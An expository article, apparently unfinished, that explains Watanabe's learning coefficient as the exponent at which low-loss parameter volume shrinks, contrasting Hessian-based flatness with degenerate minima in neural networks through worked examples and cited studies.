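# The Learning Coefficient as the Exponent at Which Low-Loss Volume Shrinks

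## Parameters, loss and the set of near-minimal parameters

The learning coefficient describes how plentiful a statistical model's nearly best parameters are. The parameters whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum fill some volume of parameter space. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks roughly as a power of ε, and the learning coefficient is the exponent. Sumio Watanabe introduced it in 2001 as part of singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry to study models in which many different parameters give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models, and researchers have recently used the coefficient to measure how complex a trained network is.

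### Loss and excess loss

A model with d parameters is a family of predictions, one for each list of numbers w = (w₁, …, w_d). In a neural network the parameters are the weights, and d may be in the billions. Each w is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a loss function assigns every point a score, lower for better predictions. The usual choice is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, averaged over cases. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that mean squared error and the cross-entropy loss of language models are both instances of it.

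Averaging over the examples in a training set gives the training loss, which would come out differently with a different sample. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, therefore define the coefficient through the average over the whole process that generates the data. This average is the population loss L(w). Subtracting its lowest value leaves the excess loss,

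K(w) = L(w) − min L,

which is zero at the best parameters and positive everywhere else.

For log-likelihood losses, K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p_w minus its smallest attainable value, where q is the true distribution of the data and p_w is the distribution that the model predicts at w. The divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p_w(x)) over data from q. It equals the extra length, per observation, of a message that encodes data from q with a code built for p_w. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) write the divergence as L(w) minus the entropy of q, which does not depend on w. If some parameter reproduces q exactly, the truth is called realizable, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of q, and K(w) equals the divergence.

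For example, suppose the data are flips of a fair coin and the model has one parameter, the probability w of heads. Then K(w) = −½ log(4w(1 − w)), which is zero at w = ½, about 0.020 at w = 0.6, and close to 2(w − ½)² near the minimum.

### A model with a whole curve of best parameters

The coin has a single best parameter. Networks usually have many, and two weights are enough to see why. Let the model predict f(x) = w₁w₂x, so that the input passes through one weight and then another. Suppose that the true relation is y = x plus Gaussian noise of variance one, and that x has mean zero and variance one. The excess loss is

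K(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The excess loss depends only on the product of the weights. Every point on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 fits the truth perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1). The parameters with zero excess loss form the minimum set W₀, which here is a curve with two branches. If the true slope were 0, the excess loss would be ½w₁²w₂² and W₀ would be the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses a crossing of this kind as a first example of a singular loss.

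The two-weight model is the smallest case of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices. A single matrix could compute the same function, but Furman and Lau stress that the geometry of the network's parameter space is far from trivial. In common nonlinear networks, too, different weights can give the same function. For example, a rectifier (ReLU) unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the weights into the unit by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the network's function unchanged.

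### The volume V(ε), and why the region needs a boundary

For a tolerance ε > 0, the near-minimal set contains every parameter w in some region W with K(w) < ε, and V(ε) is the volume of that set. Furman and Lau motivate it by asking "how many parameters are almost as good as the best parameter?" Because the parameter space is continuous, we use volume instead of a count. For the coin, the near-minimal set is an interval around ½, and V(ε) is its length, roughly √(2ε).

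The region W has to be bounded. In the two-weight model, the near-minimal set is a strip along the hyperbola. Its width falls as 1/w₁ as w₁ grows, but this is too slow to keep the total area finite, so the strip has infinite area over the whole plane for every ε. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves a general result of this sort for rectifier networks with one hidden layer. The proof starts with a small box of volume v inside the near-minimal set. Multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α moves the box without changing the loss. If the layers have equally many weights, the new box also has volume v, and a large enough α makes it disjoint from the old one. Repeating this step gives infinitely many disjoint boxes of volume v. If the layers differ in size, a single rescaling can make the box's volume arbitrarily large. Every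 minimum, except those with a layer of zeros, therefore has infinite volume, so volume cannot be used to distinguish them.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that several pixel positions were unused throughout their validation set of handwritten digits. The weights attached to those pixels could therefore take any value without changing the network's behaviour on that set.

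There are several ways to make the volume finite. Watanabe's theory takes W to be closed and bounded. Lau and colleagues count only the volume in a small ball around one minimum w\*, which gives a local version of V(ε). Scherlis and Belrose weight the space by the Gaussian distribution from which training draws its initial weights, so the whole space has volume one. Levine also weights volume by a probability density, but on a bounded region. If the density stays between two positive constants on that region, it changes V(ε) by at most a constant factor and does not change the rate at which V(ε) shrinks.

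The two-weight model has a finite V(ε) inside the square where both weights lie between −2 and 2. The condition K < ε means that w₁w₂ differs from 1 by less than √(2ε), so the points that satisfy it form a strip around each branch of the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Integrating the width of the strips along both branches gives a total area of about 7.84√ε.

### Power laws, exponents and constants

A relation of the form V(ε) = Cε^p is a power law with exponent p and constant C. Taking logarithms gives log V = log C + p log ε, so the plot of log V against log ε is a straight line with slope p and intercept log C.

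We can compare the two-weight model with a linear regression on two independent inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose true weights are both 1. The regression's excess loss is K = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)², so its near-minimal set is a disc of area 2πε. Both models have two parameters, and (1, 1) minimizes the loss of both.

| Tolerance ε | Area for the valley, K = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² | Area for the bowl |
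|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.79 | 0.063 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.078 | 0.00063 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0078 | 0.0000063 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the valley's area falls by a factor of 10 and the bowl's by a factor of 100. On a log-log plot of area against tolerance, the valley's slope is therefore ½ and the bowl's is 1.

The constant C depends on the units of the weights and the loss, but the exponent p does not. Expressing every weight in units half as large multiplies all volumes by 2^d, and measuring the loss in bits instead of natural-logarithm units (nats) also changes C. Whatever the constants, the smaller exponent gives the larger volume once the tolerance is small enough. For example, the volumes 100ε and 0.01ε^(1/2) are 1 and 0.001 at ε = 0.01 and equal at ε = 10⁻⁸, and the second is larger below that. But 10⁻⁸ may be a much finer tolerance than anyone needs for a real network,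 so the constants may still determine which volume is larger in practice.

### Curvature and the Hessian

The traditional description of a minimum uses its curvature. The first derivatives of K are zero there, so the second derivatives, which make up the Hessian matrix H, give the leading behaviour. With two parameters, H is a 2×2 matrix with two perpendicular eigenvectors. Its eigenvalues μ₁ and μ₂ are the curvatures along those directions, so near the minimum K ≈ ½(μ₁u₁² + μ₂u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the distances from the minimum along each eigenvector. The determinant of H is μ₁μ₂.

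If both eigenvalues are positive, the near-minimal set is close to an ellipse that reaches a distance √(2ε/μ₁) in one direction and √(2ε/μ₂) in the other. Steeper curvature makes the ellipse narrower. (In d dimensions the volume of such a bowl shrinks as ε^(d/2), with the determinant entering only the constant.)

For the bowl in the table, both eigenvalues are 1. For the valley, the Hessian at the point (a, 1/a) has 1/a² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. Its determinant is zero, so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + 1/a². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss stays flat. The other eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss rises across the curve. It equals 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the function is the same at all three points. Dinh and colleagues proved that if the Hessian at a minimum of a one-hidden-layer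 rectifier network is not entirely zero, rescaling the parameters can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large without changing the network's predictions.

A minimum whose Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue is called singular, or degenerate. The ellipse formula does not apply at such a point, because when μ₂ = 0 the distance √(2ε/μ₂) is infinite and the quadratic approximation no longer gives a finite volume.

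### Low-loss volume as a measure of simplicity

Interest in this volume began with the question of how many bits it takes to describe a network. The minimum description length principle selects the model that minimizes the total bits needed to describe the model and its errors. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, observed that a network takes fewer bits to describe if some of its weights can be imprecise. They added noise to the weights during training and adapted each weight's noise level to balance the bits saved on the weights against the bits added by larger errors.

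In 1994, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expressed the idea as a volume in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They fix a tolerable error and place a box around an acceptable weight vector, with edges parallel to the weight axes, so that the error stays tolerable throughout. The number of bits needed to describe the weights is then minus the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant. Their algorithm minimizes training error plus a multiple of this number. In ten comparisons on a noisy classification task with 200 training points, their method's error rate was 0.00 to 0.25 percentage points above the lowest achievable, compared with 1.10 to 1.37 points for ordinary training. Their longer article, *Flat Minima* (1997), is the usual reference for the idea.

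Hochreiter and Schmidhuber chose boxes to keep the algorithm simple, but in the two-weight model a box around (1, 1) cannot follow the bend of the valley. The largest box that fits has edges of about √(2ε) and an area of about 2ε. Its area therefore shrinks in proportion to ε, as it would for a bowl, while the valley's area shrinks only as ε^(1/2).

Lau and colleagues also count bits, but they use the whole near-minimal set. Singling out that set within a region W takes −log₂(V(ε)/Vol(W)) bits. In the square of area 16, at ε = 10⁻⁴, this is 7.7 bits for the valley and 14.6 for the bowl. Each halving of ε adds a number of bits equal to the exponent, which is 1/2 for the valley and 1 for the bowl.

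The best tolerance ε depends on the amount of data. Urdshals and colleagues analyse a two-part message in which the sender describes a distribution to within ε, then sends n observations encoded with it. The first part has length log(Vol(W)/V(ε)), and the imprecision lengthens the second by up to about nε. If V(ε) = Cε^p, the total is smallest at ε = p/n. More data therefore justifies a smaller tolerance, and the length of the description comes to depend mainly on how V behaves at small ε. Classical treatments of description length reached such results only for models whose parameters are all distinguishable and whose minima are non-degenerate, which excludes neural networks.

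Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameters before seeing data. If the prior is uniform on W, the near-minimal set has prior probability V(ε)/Vol(W), the same fraction as in the bit count. After n observations, each parameter's weight has been multiplied by roughly e^(−nK(w)), so parameters with K(w) well above 1/n have negligible weight, and the total remaining weight is close to the prior probability of the set with tolerance 1/n. These probabilities can be extremely small. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a one in 10 to the power 360 million chance that randomly initialized weights would land within 0.01 nats of the trained model's predictions.

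Researchers also disagree about whether volume explains why trained networks predict well on new data. According to the volume hypothesis, the low-error parameters that generalize well fill far more space than those that generalize badly, so almost any training method would find them. Tests have given conflicting results. Networks found by drawing random weights until they fitted the training set generalized worse than trained ones, while density estimates using techniques from molecular dynamics favoured the hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*) noticed that the random-draw experiments had used at most 32 training examples and the density estimates many more. They estimated volumes for networks with binary weights, trained on 30, 300 and 600 images, and found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the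 training set grew.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found a case where more volume goes with worse predictions. Networks trained on large datasets occupied less volume in the training loss of a small dataset than networks trained on the small dataset alone, but generalized much better. Both of these studies measure volume at a given level of training error, which is different from the rate at which V(ε) shrinks in the population loss.

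The number of parameters does not determine how fast V(ε) shrinks, since the valley and the bowl both have two parameters but shrink at different rates. The set of minima does not determine it either. The losses w² and w⁴ are both zero only at w = 0, but their near-minimal intervals have lengths 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also compares two losses that have the same zero set but differ in how their volumes scale.

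## Volume around a quadratic minimum: the ε^(d/2) law and the Hessian determinant

Only w² has positive curvature at its minimum, not w⁴. When the curvature is positive in every direction, we can calculate the volume V(ε) with elementary geometry, and the Hessian is all we need to know about the loss.

### Deriving the volume

Put the origin of parameter space at the minimum and suppose that the excess loss is exactly quadratic, K(w) = ½wᵀHw, with all d eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_d of H positive. Rotating the axes so that they lie along the eigenvectors changes no volumes, and in the rotated coordinates

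K = ½(μ₁u₁² + … + μ_d u_d²).

The condition K < ε then describes the inside of an ellipsoid whose i-th semi-axis is √(2ε/μ_i), as for the ellipse in two dimensions.

Now measure each coordinate in units of its own semi-axis. The ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius one, whose volume is π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1). The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and for even d the denominator is simply (d/2)!. Going back to the original units multiplies this volume by the product of the semi-axes, (2ε)^(d/2)/√(μ₁μ₂⋯μ_d). The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of H, so

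V(ε) = (2πε)^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) √det H).

The volume scales as ε^(d/2) because each of the d semi-axes is proportional to √ε. The determinant appears under a square root because the i-th semi-axis is also proportional to 1/√μ_i. The 2 comes from the ½ in the loss, while π and Γ come from the volume of the unit ball and depend only on the number of parameters. Their effect can be large, since the unit ball has volume 3.14 in two dimensions and 0.026 in twenty.

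With one parameter, the formula gives a length of 2√(2ε/μ). The coin's curvature at w = ½ is 4, so the length is √(2ε), as found earlier. With two parameters, the formula gives an area of 2πε/√(μ₁μ₂), so curvatures of 1 and 100 give V ≈ 0.628ε. At ε = 0.01, the low-loss region is an ellipse with semi-axes 0.141 and 0.0141 and area 0.00628.

Halving ε divides the volume by 2^(d/2), regardless of the curvatures. In a model with 20 parameters, that is a factor of 1,024. Quadrupling one curvature halves the corresponding semi-axis and therefore halves the volume at every ε.

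Most losses are only approximately quadratic, but the law still holds in the limit as ε → 0. The quadratic part of K is at least ½μ_min|u|², where μ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and |u| is the distance from the minimum. For a smooth loss, the remaining terms are at most a constant times |u|³, so they become negligible relative to the quadratic part near the minimum. For any small δ > 0, K therefore lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times its quadratic part close enough to the minimum. For small enough ε, the true volume then lies between the formula's values at ε/(1 + δ) and ε/(1 − δ), so its ratio to the formula tends to one. This argument fails if μ_min is zero.

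For the coin, the approximation improves quickly as ε shrinks. The exact solution of K(w) < ε is an interval of length √(1 − e^(−2ε)). At ε = 0.5 this length is 0.795, while the formula gives 1. At ε = 0.01 the exact length is 0.1407 and the formula gives 0.1414.

### The exponent sets the slope and the determinant shifts the line

Taking logarithms separates the two roles:

log V(ε) = (d/2) log ε − ½ log det H + c_d,

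where c_d = (d/2) log 2π − log Γ(d/2 + 1) depends only on d. The slope on a log-log plot is therefore d/2, and a determinant 100 times larger lowers the whole line by log 10, about 2.3, without tilting it.

Every non-degenerate minimum of a given model therefore has the same exponent. Lau and colleagues accept d/2 as a measure of complexity here, but point out that it cannot distinguish one minimum from another. Minima can differ in the constant, which Furman and Lau call "the meaningful quantity" in the classical case. If the region contains several such minima with equal loss, their volumes add, which changes only the constant.

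Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes at a range of tolerances and found a slope consistent with d/2 in Pythia 31M. A small image classifier gave a similar result between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. These results are weaker evidence for quadratic minima than they seem, because the tolerance limits how far the predictions move from those of the trained network rather than how much the loss rises, and the Gaussian weighting cuts off flat directions. Scherlis and Belrose suspect one of these choices produced the slope, since practical estimates of the learning coefficient fall below d/2.

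The same two factors appear in the Bayesian weight left after n observations, which for a uniform prior is roughly proportional to the integral of e^(−nK(w)). Grouping parameters by their excess loss turns this into n∫e^(−nε)V(ε)dε, and inserting the volume formula gives

(2π/n)^(d/2) / √det H.

The gamma function cancels, and 1/n takes the place of the tolerance. Statisticians usually derive this result directly by replacing the loss with its quadratic part, and they call it Laplace's approximation.

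*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) explains how this affects the choice between models. The logarithm of the evidence, meaning the probability of the data averaged over the prior, equals the log-likelihood at the best fit minus (d/2) log n, plus terms that stay bounded as n grows. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, keeps the (d/2) log n term, which comes from the exponent, and drops the bounded terms, which include the determinant of the per-observation Hessian. When comparing two minima of the same model, it makes sense to keep the determinant and drop (d/2) log n, which is the same for both and cancels.

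### The determinant as a measure of flatness

This reasoning led several groups to measure the flatness of a minimum by log det H or something close to it. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025), however, defines flatness by the greatest change in the loss around a point, so a flat minimum of a smooth loss must locally minimize the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. By that standard, a minimum with curvatures of 10 and 10 is flatter than one with curvatures of 1 and 100, although both have the same volume.

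Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used Laplace's approximation to estimate the Bayesian evidence. They assumed a Gaussian prior, which corresponds to adding a penalty ½κ|w|² to the training cost. The estimate multiplies the likelihood and prior terms at the minimum by an Occam factor, the product of √(κ/μ_i) over all parameters, where the μ_i are the curvatures of the penalized cost. This factor is roughly the fraction of the prior's parameter space consistent with the data.

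They trained a logistic regression on 800 images to separate handwritten zeros from ones. When they randomized the labels, the evidence was higher for pure guessing than for the regression at every penalty strength. With the true labels, the evidence was higher for the regression once the penalty was strong enough, and it peaked at the same strength that gave the lowest test loss. This case suits the determinant because the penalized regression has a single minimum and the penalty adds κ to every Hessian eigenvalue, so none can be zero.

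For deep networks, Smith and Le named two obstacles, the size of the Hessian and "degeneracy". They used "degeneracy" to mean the equivalent minima that result from permuting hidden units, though Lau and colleagues cite the remark as a recognition of degenerate minima. Permuting k units can produce k! separate copies of a minimum. These copies multiply the volume by k! but don't change the exponent, so they are a much milder problem than a zero eigenvalue.

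Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, did address zero eigenvalues. They defined the entropy of a minimum as −(1/2d) log det H, which is larger for wider minima, and argued that when data are scarce a wide minimum can be preferable to a deeper, narrower one. They trained a 1,320-parameter network on 500 small images to tell airplanes from cars. Over 50 runs, ordinary stochastic gradient descent (training on small random batches) found minima with higher average entropy than a version with uncorrelated noise of the same size. The networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent all fitted the training set perfectly, and those with higher entropy tended to make fewer errors on new images.

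But Zhang and colleagues computed the entropies in these experiments from only the larger eigenvalues of the Hessian, not its full determinant. About a tenth of the eigenvalues were slightly negative and others were positive but close to zero, and they could not tell which of these reflected numerical error. They therefore ignored every eigenvalue smaller than the magnitude of the most negative one. In the two-weight linear model, they also discarded the exact zero eigenvalue along the valley. They concluded that "a more nuanced metric is needed" for flat minima with singular Hessians.

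Zhang and colleagues also stated that using the determinant makes the entropy independent of the model's parameterization, but this is true only for some changes of parameters. Substituting w = Aw′, for an invertible matrix A, multiplies the determinant by (det A)², so the determinant stays the same only if the substitution preserves volume. Rescaling two layers with the same number of weights by α and 1/α preserves volume, but changing the units of all the weights does not.

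Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, had already avoided the small eigenvalues by summing the logarithms of only the k largest. They trained some networks on extra images with deliberately wrong labels to obtain minima that generalize badly. In a network of 3,781 parameters, the bad minima had much larger top eigenvalues than the good ones, although all fitted the 512 correctly labelled training images. Most eigenvalues were close to zero. The sum separated good minima from very bad ones but varied among minima that generalized equally well. Wu and colleagues suspected that the Hessian gives "only a rough estimate" of the volume and asked for a less local measure.

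Both experiments therefore support a link between large curvatures and poor generalization, but they don't test the volume formula. That formula requires every eigenvalue, and the smallest eigenvalues contribute the longest axes.

Recent papers still use the Hessian determinant. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (2024) introduces Det-SAM, a training method that seeks minima with a small Hessian determinant. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) models training as a random process with learning rate η and batch size B, and derives that the probability of being near a given minimum is proportional to (2πη/B)^(d/2)/√det H. This is Laplace's approximation again, with η/B in place of 1/n. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), Hennick and De Baerdemacker object to an earlier model of this kind because it requires quadratic minima,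 whereas neural networks have degenerate ones.

### What happens when a curvature goes to zero

Suppose there are two parameters, u₁ and u₂, with K = ½(u₁² + μ₂u₂²), and the region is the square where both lie between −1 and 1. The tolerance stays fixed at ε = 10⁻⁴ while μ₂ falls.

| Curvature μ₂ | Area from the formula | True area within the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00063 | 0.00063 |
| 10⁻² | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
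| 10⁻⁴ | 0.063 | 0.051 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.63 | 0.057 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.3 | 0.057 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.057 |

As μ₂ falls, the ellipse grows longer. The two areas agree until μ₂ drops below 2ε, when the ellipse's tips extend beyond the square and the formula includes area outside it. At μ₂ = 10⁻⁸ the formula gives 6.3, although the whole square has area 4. The true area is at most that of the part of the square where |u₁| < √(2ε), which is 4√(2ε), or about 0.057.

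The area stays finite, but the formula no longer applies because its derivation assumes that the whole ellipsoid fits inside the region. For any fixed positive μ₂, the ellipse fits once ε is small enough (here, below μ₂/2), and the ε^(d/2) law then applies, though perhaps only at tolerances too small to matter in practice. When μ₂ = 0, no ε is small enough. The area is then 4√(2ε) for every ε below ½, so the exponent is ½ instead of 1.

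As a flatness measure, log det H fails for a different reason. It equals minus infinity at every minimum where H has a zero eigenvalue, no matter how many there are, so it cannot rank these minima by flatness. Lau and colleagues call it ill-defined for neural networks for this reason. Leaving out the zero eigenvalues makes the value finite but does not by itself recover the volume, because the edge of the region or the higher-order terms of the loss limit the near-minimal set along directions of zero curvature, and H contains neither.

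## The learning coefficient defined by the shrinking of volume

Around a degenerate minimum the ellipsoid formula fails, but the volume still shrinks in a regular way. Suppose that the region W is closed and bounded, and that K is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Then, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) = C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) (1 + o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero. The constant C is positive, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out and leaves an ordinary power law. For the crossing axes of ½w₁²w₂², m is 2.

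Mathematicians knew expansions of this kind before statisticians used them. Grulha (2026), in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets*, traces them to Atiyah, Varchenko and Igusa. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the law from Hironaka's theorem on changes of coordinates. This derivation also explains why λ must be a ratio of whole numbers.

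A non-degenerate minimum has λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the valley of the two-weight model has λ = ½. The exponent at a minimum in the interior of W is at most d/2, so degeneracy can only lower it. The first derivatives vanish at an interior minimum w\*, so near it K(w) is at most A|w − w\*|² for some constant A. The near-minimal set therefore contains a ball of radius √(ε/A), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and V(ε) cannot shrink faster than that.

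In algebraic geometry, λ is the real log canonical threshold of K. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) points out that real thresholds, unlike complex ones, can exceed one. For example, the bowl w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄² has λ = 2. Conventions also differ by a factor of two. When K is a sum of squares f₁² + … + f_r², Lin (2012), in *Useful Facts about RLCT*, assigns the functions f_i a threshold of 2λ.

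### Two limits and a count of bits

Taking logarithms of the law gives

log V(ε) = λ log ε + (m − 1) log log(1/ε) + log C + o(1).

After division by log ε, every term on the right except the first tends to zero, so

λ = lim log V(ε) / log ε.

We can also compare the volumes at two tolerances, one half the other. The constant C cancels from the ratio V(ε/2)/V(ε), the ratio of the two logarithmic factors tends to one, and what remains is 2^(−λ). Hence

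λ = lim −log₂[V(ε/2)/V(ε)].

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) define the learning coefficient as this second limit. They also apply the definition to parts of a network. To get a coefficient for one attention head (a component that carries information between positions in a text), they let that head's weights vary and hold the rest fixed.

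In the earlier count of bits, the second limit means that λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. With λ = ¼, one extra bit is enough to halve the error four times, making it 16 times smaller.

The exponent also determines how the length of a two-part message grows with the amount of data. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code has a total length, beyond that of the ideal code for the data, of

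λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

nats, plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. When m = 1, doubling a large data set therefore adds about λ bits. The proof assumes a realizable truth, a finite set of possible observations and model probabilities that stay above some positive floor.

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) prefer to think of 2λ as the effective number of parameters. This number is d at a non-degenerate minimum and 1 in the two-weight valley, where the loss rises in only one direction. It need not be an integer, which they admit "may be disconcerting", but they argue that no other count makes geometric sense.

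### Two exact calculations

Let K = w^(2k) for a single parameter w and a positive integer k. Then K < ε means |w| < ε^(1/(2k)), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/(2k)) and λ = 1/(2k). A flatter minimum has a smaller exponent, which is ½ for w², ¼ for w⁴ and 1/16 for w¹⁶.

Lau and colleagues use the last of these to show that λ depends on the data as well as on the model. Their model has one parameter between 0 and 1 and mixes two functions,

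f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is simple, such as the identity, and f₂ is complicated, such as a random lookup table. If f₂ is the truth, the minimum is at w = 0 and K is proportional to w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. If f₁ is the truth, the minimum is at w = 1, K is proportional to (1 − w⁸)², and λ = ½. With both constants of proportionality set to one and ε = 10⁻⁴, the near-minimal set covers 56% of the interval in the first case and 0.13% in the second. This model needs far more precision to express the simple function than the complicated one. The learning coefficient therefore measures how complex a solution is for a given model, which may have little to do with how complex the function is in itself.

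The second calculation has two parameters. Let K = w₁²w₂⁴ on the square where both lie between −1 and 1, a loss that Lau and colleagues also use as an illustration. The condition K < ε is the same as |w₁| < √ε/w₂². When |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), the right-hand side exceeds 1, so every w₁ in the square qualifies. This band has width 2 and height 2ε^(1/4), so its area is 4ε^(1/4). For larger |w₂| the permitted values of w₁ form an interval of length 2√ε/w₂². Integrating this length over w₂ from ε^(1/4) to 1, and doubling the result to include negative w₂, gives 4ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The total is

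V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2).

The second term becomes negligible as ε shrinks, so λ = ¼, m = 1 and C = 8. The table compares this area with the area πε for the bowl w₁² + w₂², and shows how the quantities in the two limits approach ¼.

| Tolerance ε | Area for w₁²w₂⁴ | Area for w₁² + w₂² | log V / log ε for w₁²w₂⁴ | Bits to halve ε for w₁²w₂⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.76 | 0.00031 | 0.030 | 0.238 |
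| 10⁻⁸ | 0.080 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.137 | 0.249 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0080 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.175 | 0.250 |

At ε = 10⁻⁴, the degenerate loss has about 2,400 times as much low-loss area as the bowl. The first limit converges slowly because the constant 8 contributes an error of log 8 / log(1/ε), which is still 0.075 at ε = 10⁻¹². The constant cancels in the halving limit, so this error does not occur there.

### One exponent for the region, one for each minimum

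So far V(ε) has measured the low-loss volume over the whole region W, which gives the global learning coefficient. To obtain a local one, we choose a minimum w\* and measure only the volume of parameters that lie in a small ball around w\* and have loss within ε of the loss at w\*. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, compute the exponent for a ball of fixed radius, then let the radius go to zero and show that this limit always exists.

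The global coefficient is the smallest of the local coefficients on the minimum set W₀. Because W is closed and bounded, finitely many small balls cover W₀, and for small ε they contain the entire near-minimal set. V(ε) is then at least the near-minimal volume in any one ball and at most the sum of these volumes over all the balls. In a sum of finitely many power laws, the term with the smallest exponent dominates as ε goes to zero. If two balls have the same smallest exponent, the term with the larger multiplicity dominates. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) defines the global coefficient as this minimum.

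A local minimum whose loss is higher than the global minimum also has a local coefficient, but it doesn't affect the global coefficient, because the parameters around it no longer count towards V(ε) once ε is smaller than its excess loss.

For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the minimum set consists of the two axes. Near a point (0, b) on the vertical axis with b ≠ 0, w₂⁴ is close to b⁴, so the loss is close to b⁴w₁² and the local coefficient is ½. Near a point (a, 0) on the horizontal axis with a ≠ 0, the loss is close to a²w₂⁴, so the local coefficient is ¼. The local coefficient at the origin and the global coefficient are also ¼.

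The size of the ball can therefore change the coefficient. A ball of radius 0.05 around the minimum (0, 0.1) meets only the vertical axis and gives ½. A ball of radius 0.2 also contains part of the horizontal axis, near which the low-loss volume shrinks more slowly, and gives ¼. The ¼ describes other minima in the ball, not the one at its centre. When Lau and colleagues connect the local coefficient to Bayesian evidence, they exclude this case by assuming that no minimum in the ball with the same loss as w\* has a smaller coefficient than w\*. A small enough ball always meets this condition, because the coefficient at w\* already reflects the minima arbitrarily close to it. In a network with millions of weights, however, it may be hard to tell how small the ball has to be.

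### What leaves the exponent unchanged

A prior density that stays between two positive constants leaves λ and m unchanged, but one that vanishes on the minimum set can change both. Watanabe's example is Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how sharply the predictions respond to the parameters. The density is zero at singularities, and under it λ is at least d/2.

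For example, suppose that a model with one parameter w predicts the mean w² with Gaussian noise of variance one, and that the true mean is 0. Then K = ½w⁴, and the near-minimal set is the interval |w| < (2ε)^(1/4). Its length is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. Jeffreys' density is proportional to |w|, and integrating |w| over the same interval gives (2ε)^(1/2), so this prior raises λ to ½ and removes the flat minimum's advantage.

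A smooth change of coordinates leaves the exponent alone if its inverse is smooth too. Lau and colleagues give a short proof. Let φ take each old parameter w to a new parameter φ(w) with the same loss. The volume of the near-minimal set in the new coordinates is

Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det Dφ(w)| dw, taken over the w with K(w) < ε,

where Dφ is the matrix of first derivatives of φ, and its determinant is the local factor by which φ stretches volume. On a small closed ball this factor lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. Hence

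c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

When we take logarithms and divide by log ε, the constants disappear in the limit, so λ is the same in both coordinate systems. The multiplicity is also the same, because a constant factor cannot add or remove a power of the logarithm. The constant C generally changes, and so does the volume at any particular tolerance.

Dinh and colleagues' objection to curvature does not apply to the exponent. The minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the two-weight valley differ greatly in curvature, but the local coefficient is ½ at both.

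If the inverse is not smooth, the exponent can change. For example, setting w = u³ matches every w with exactly one u, but it turns the loss w² into u⁶ and lowers the exponent from ½ to 1/6. The derivative 3u² is zero at the minimum, so the stretching factor has no positive lower bound.

### The assumptions, and networks that break them

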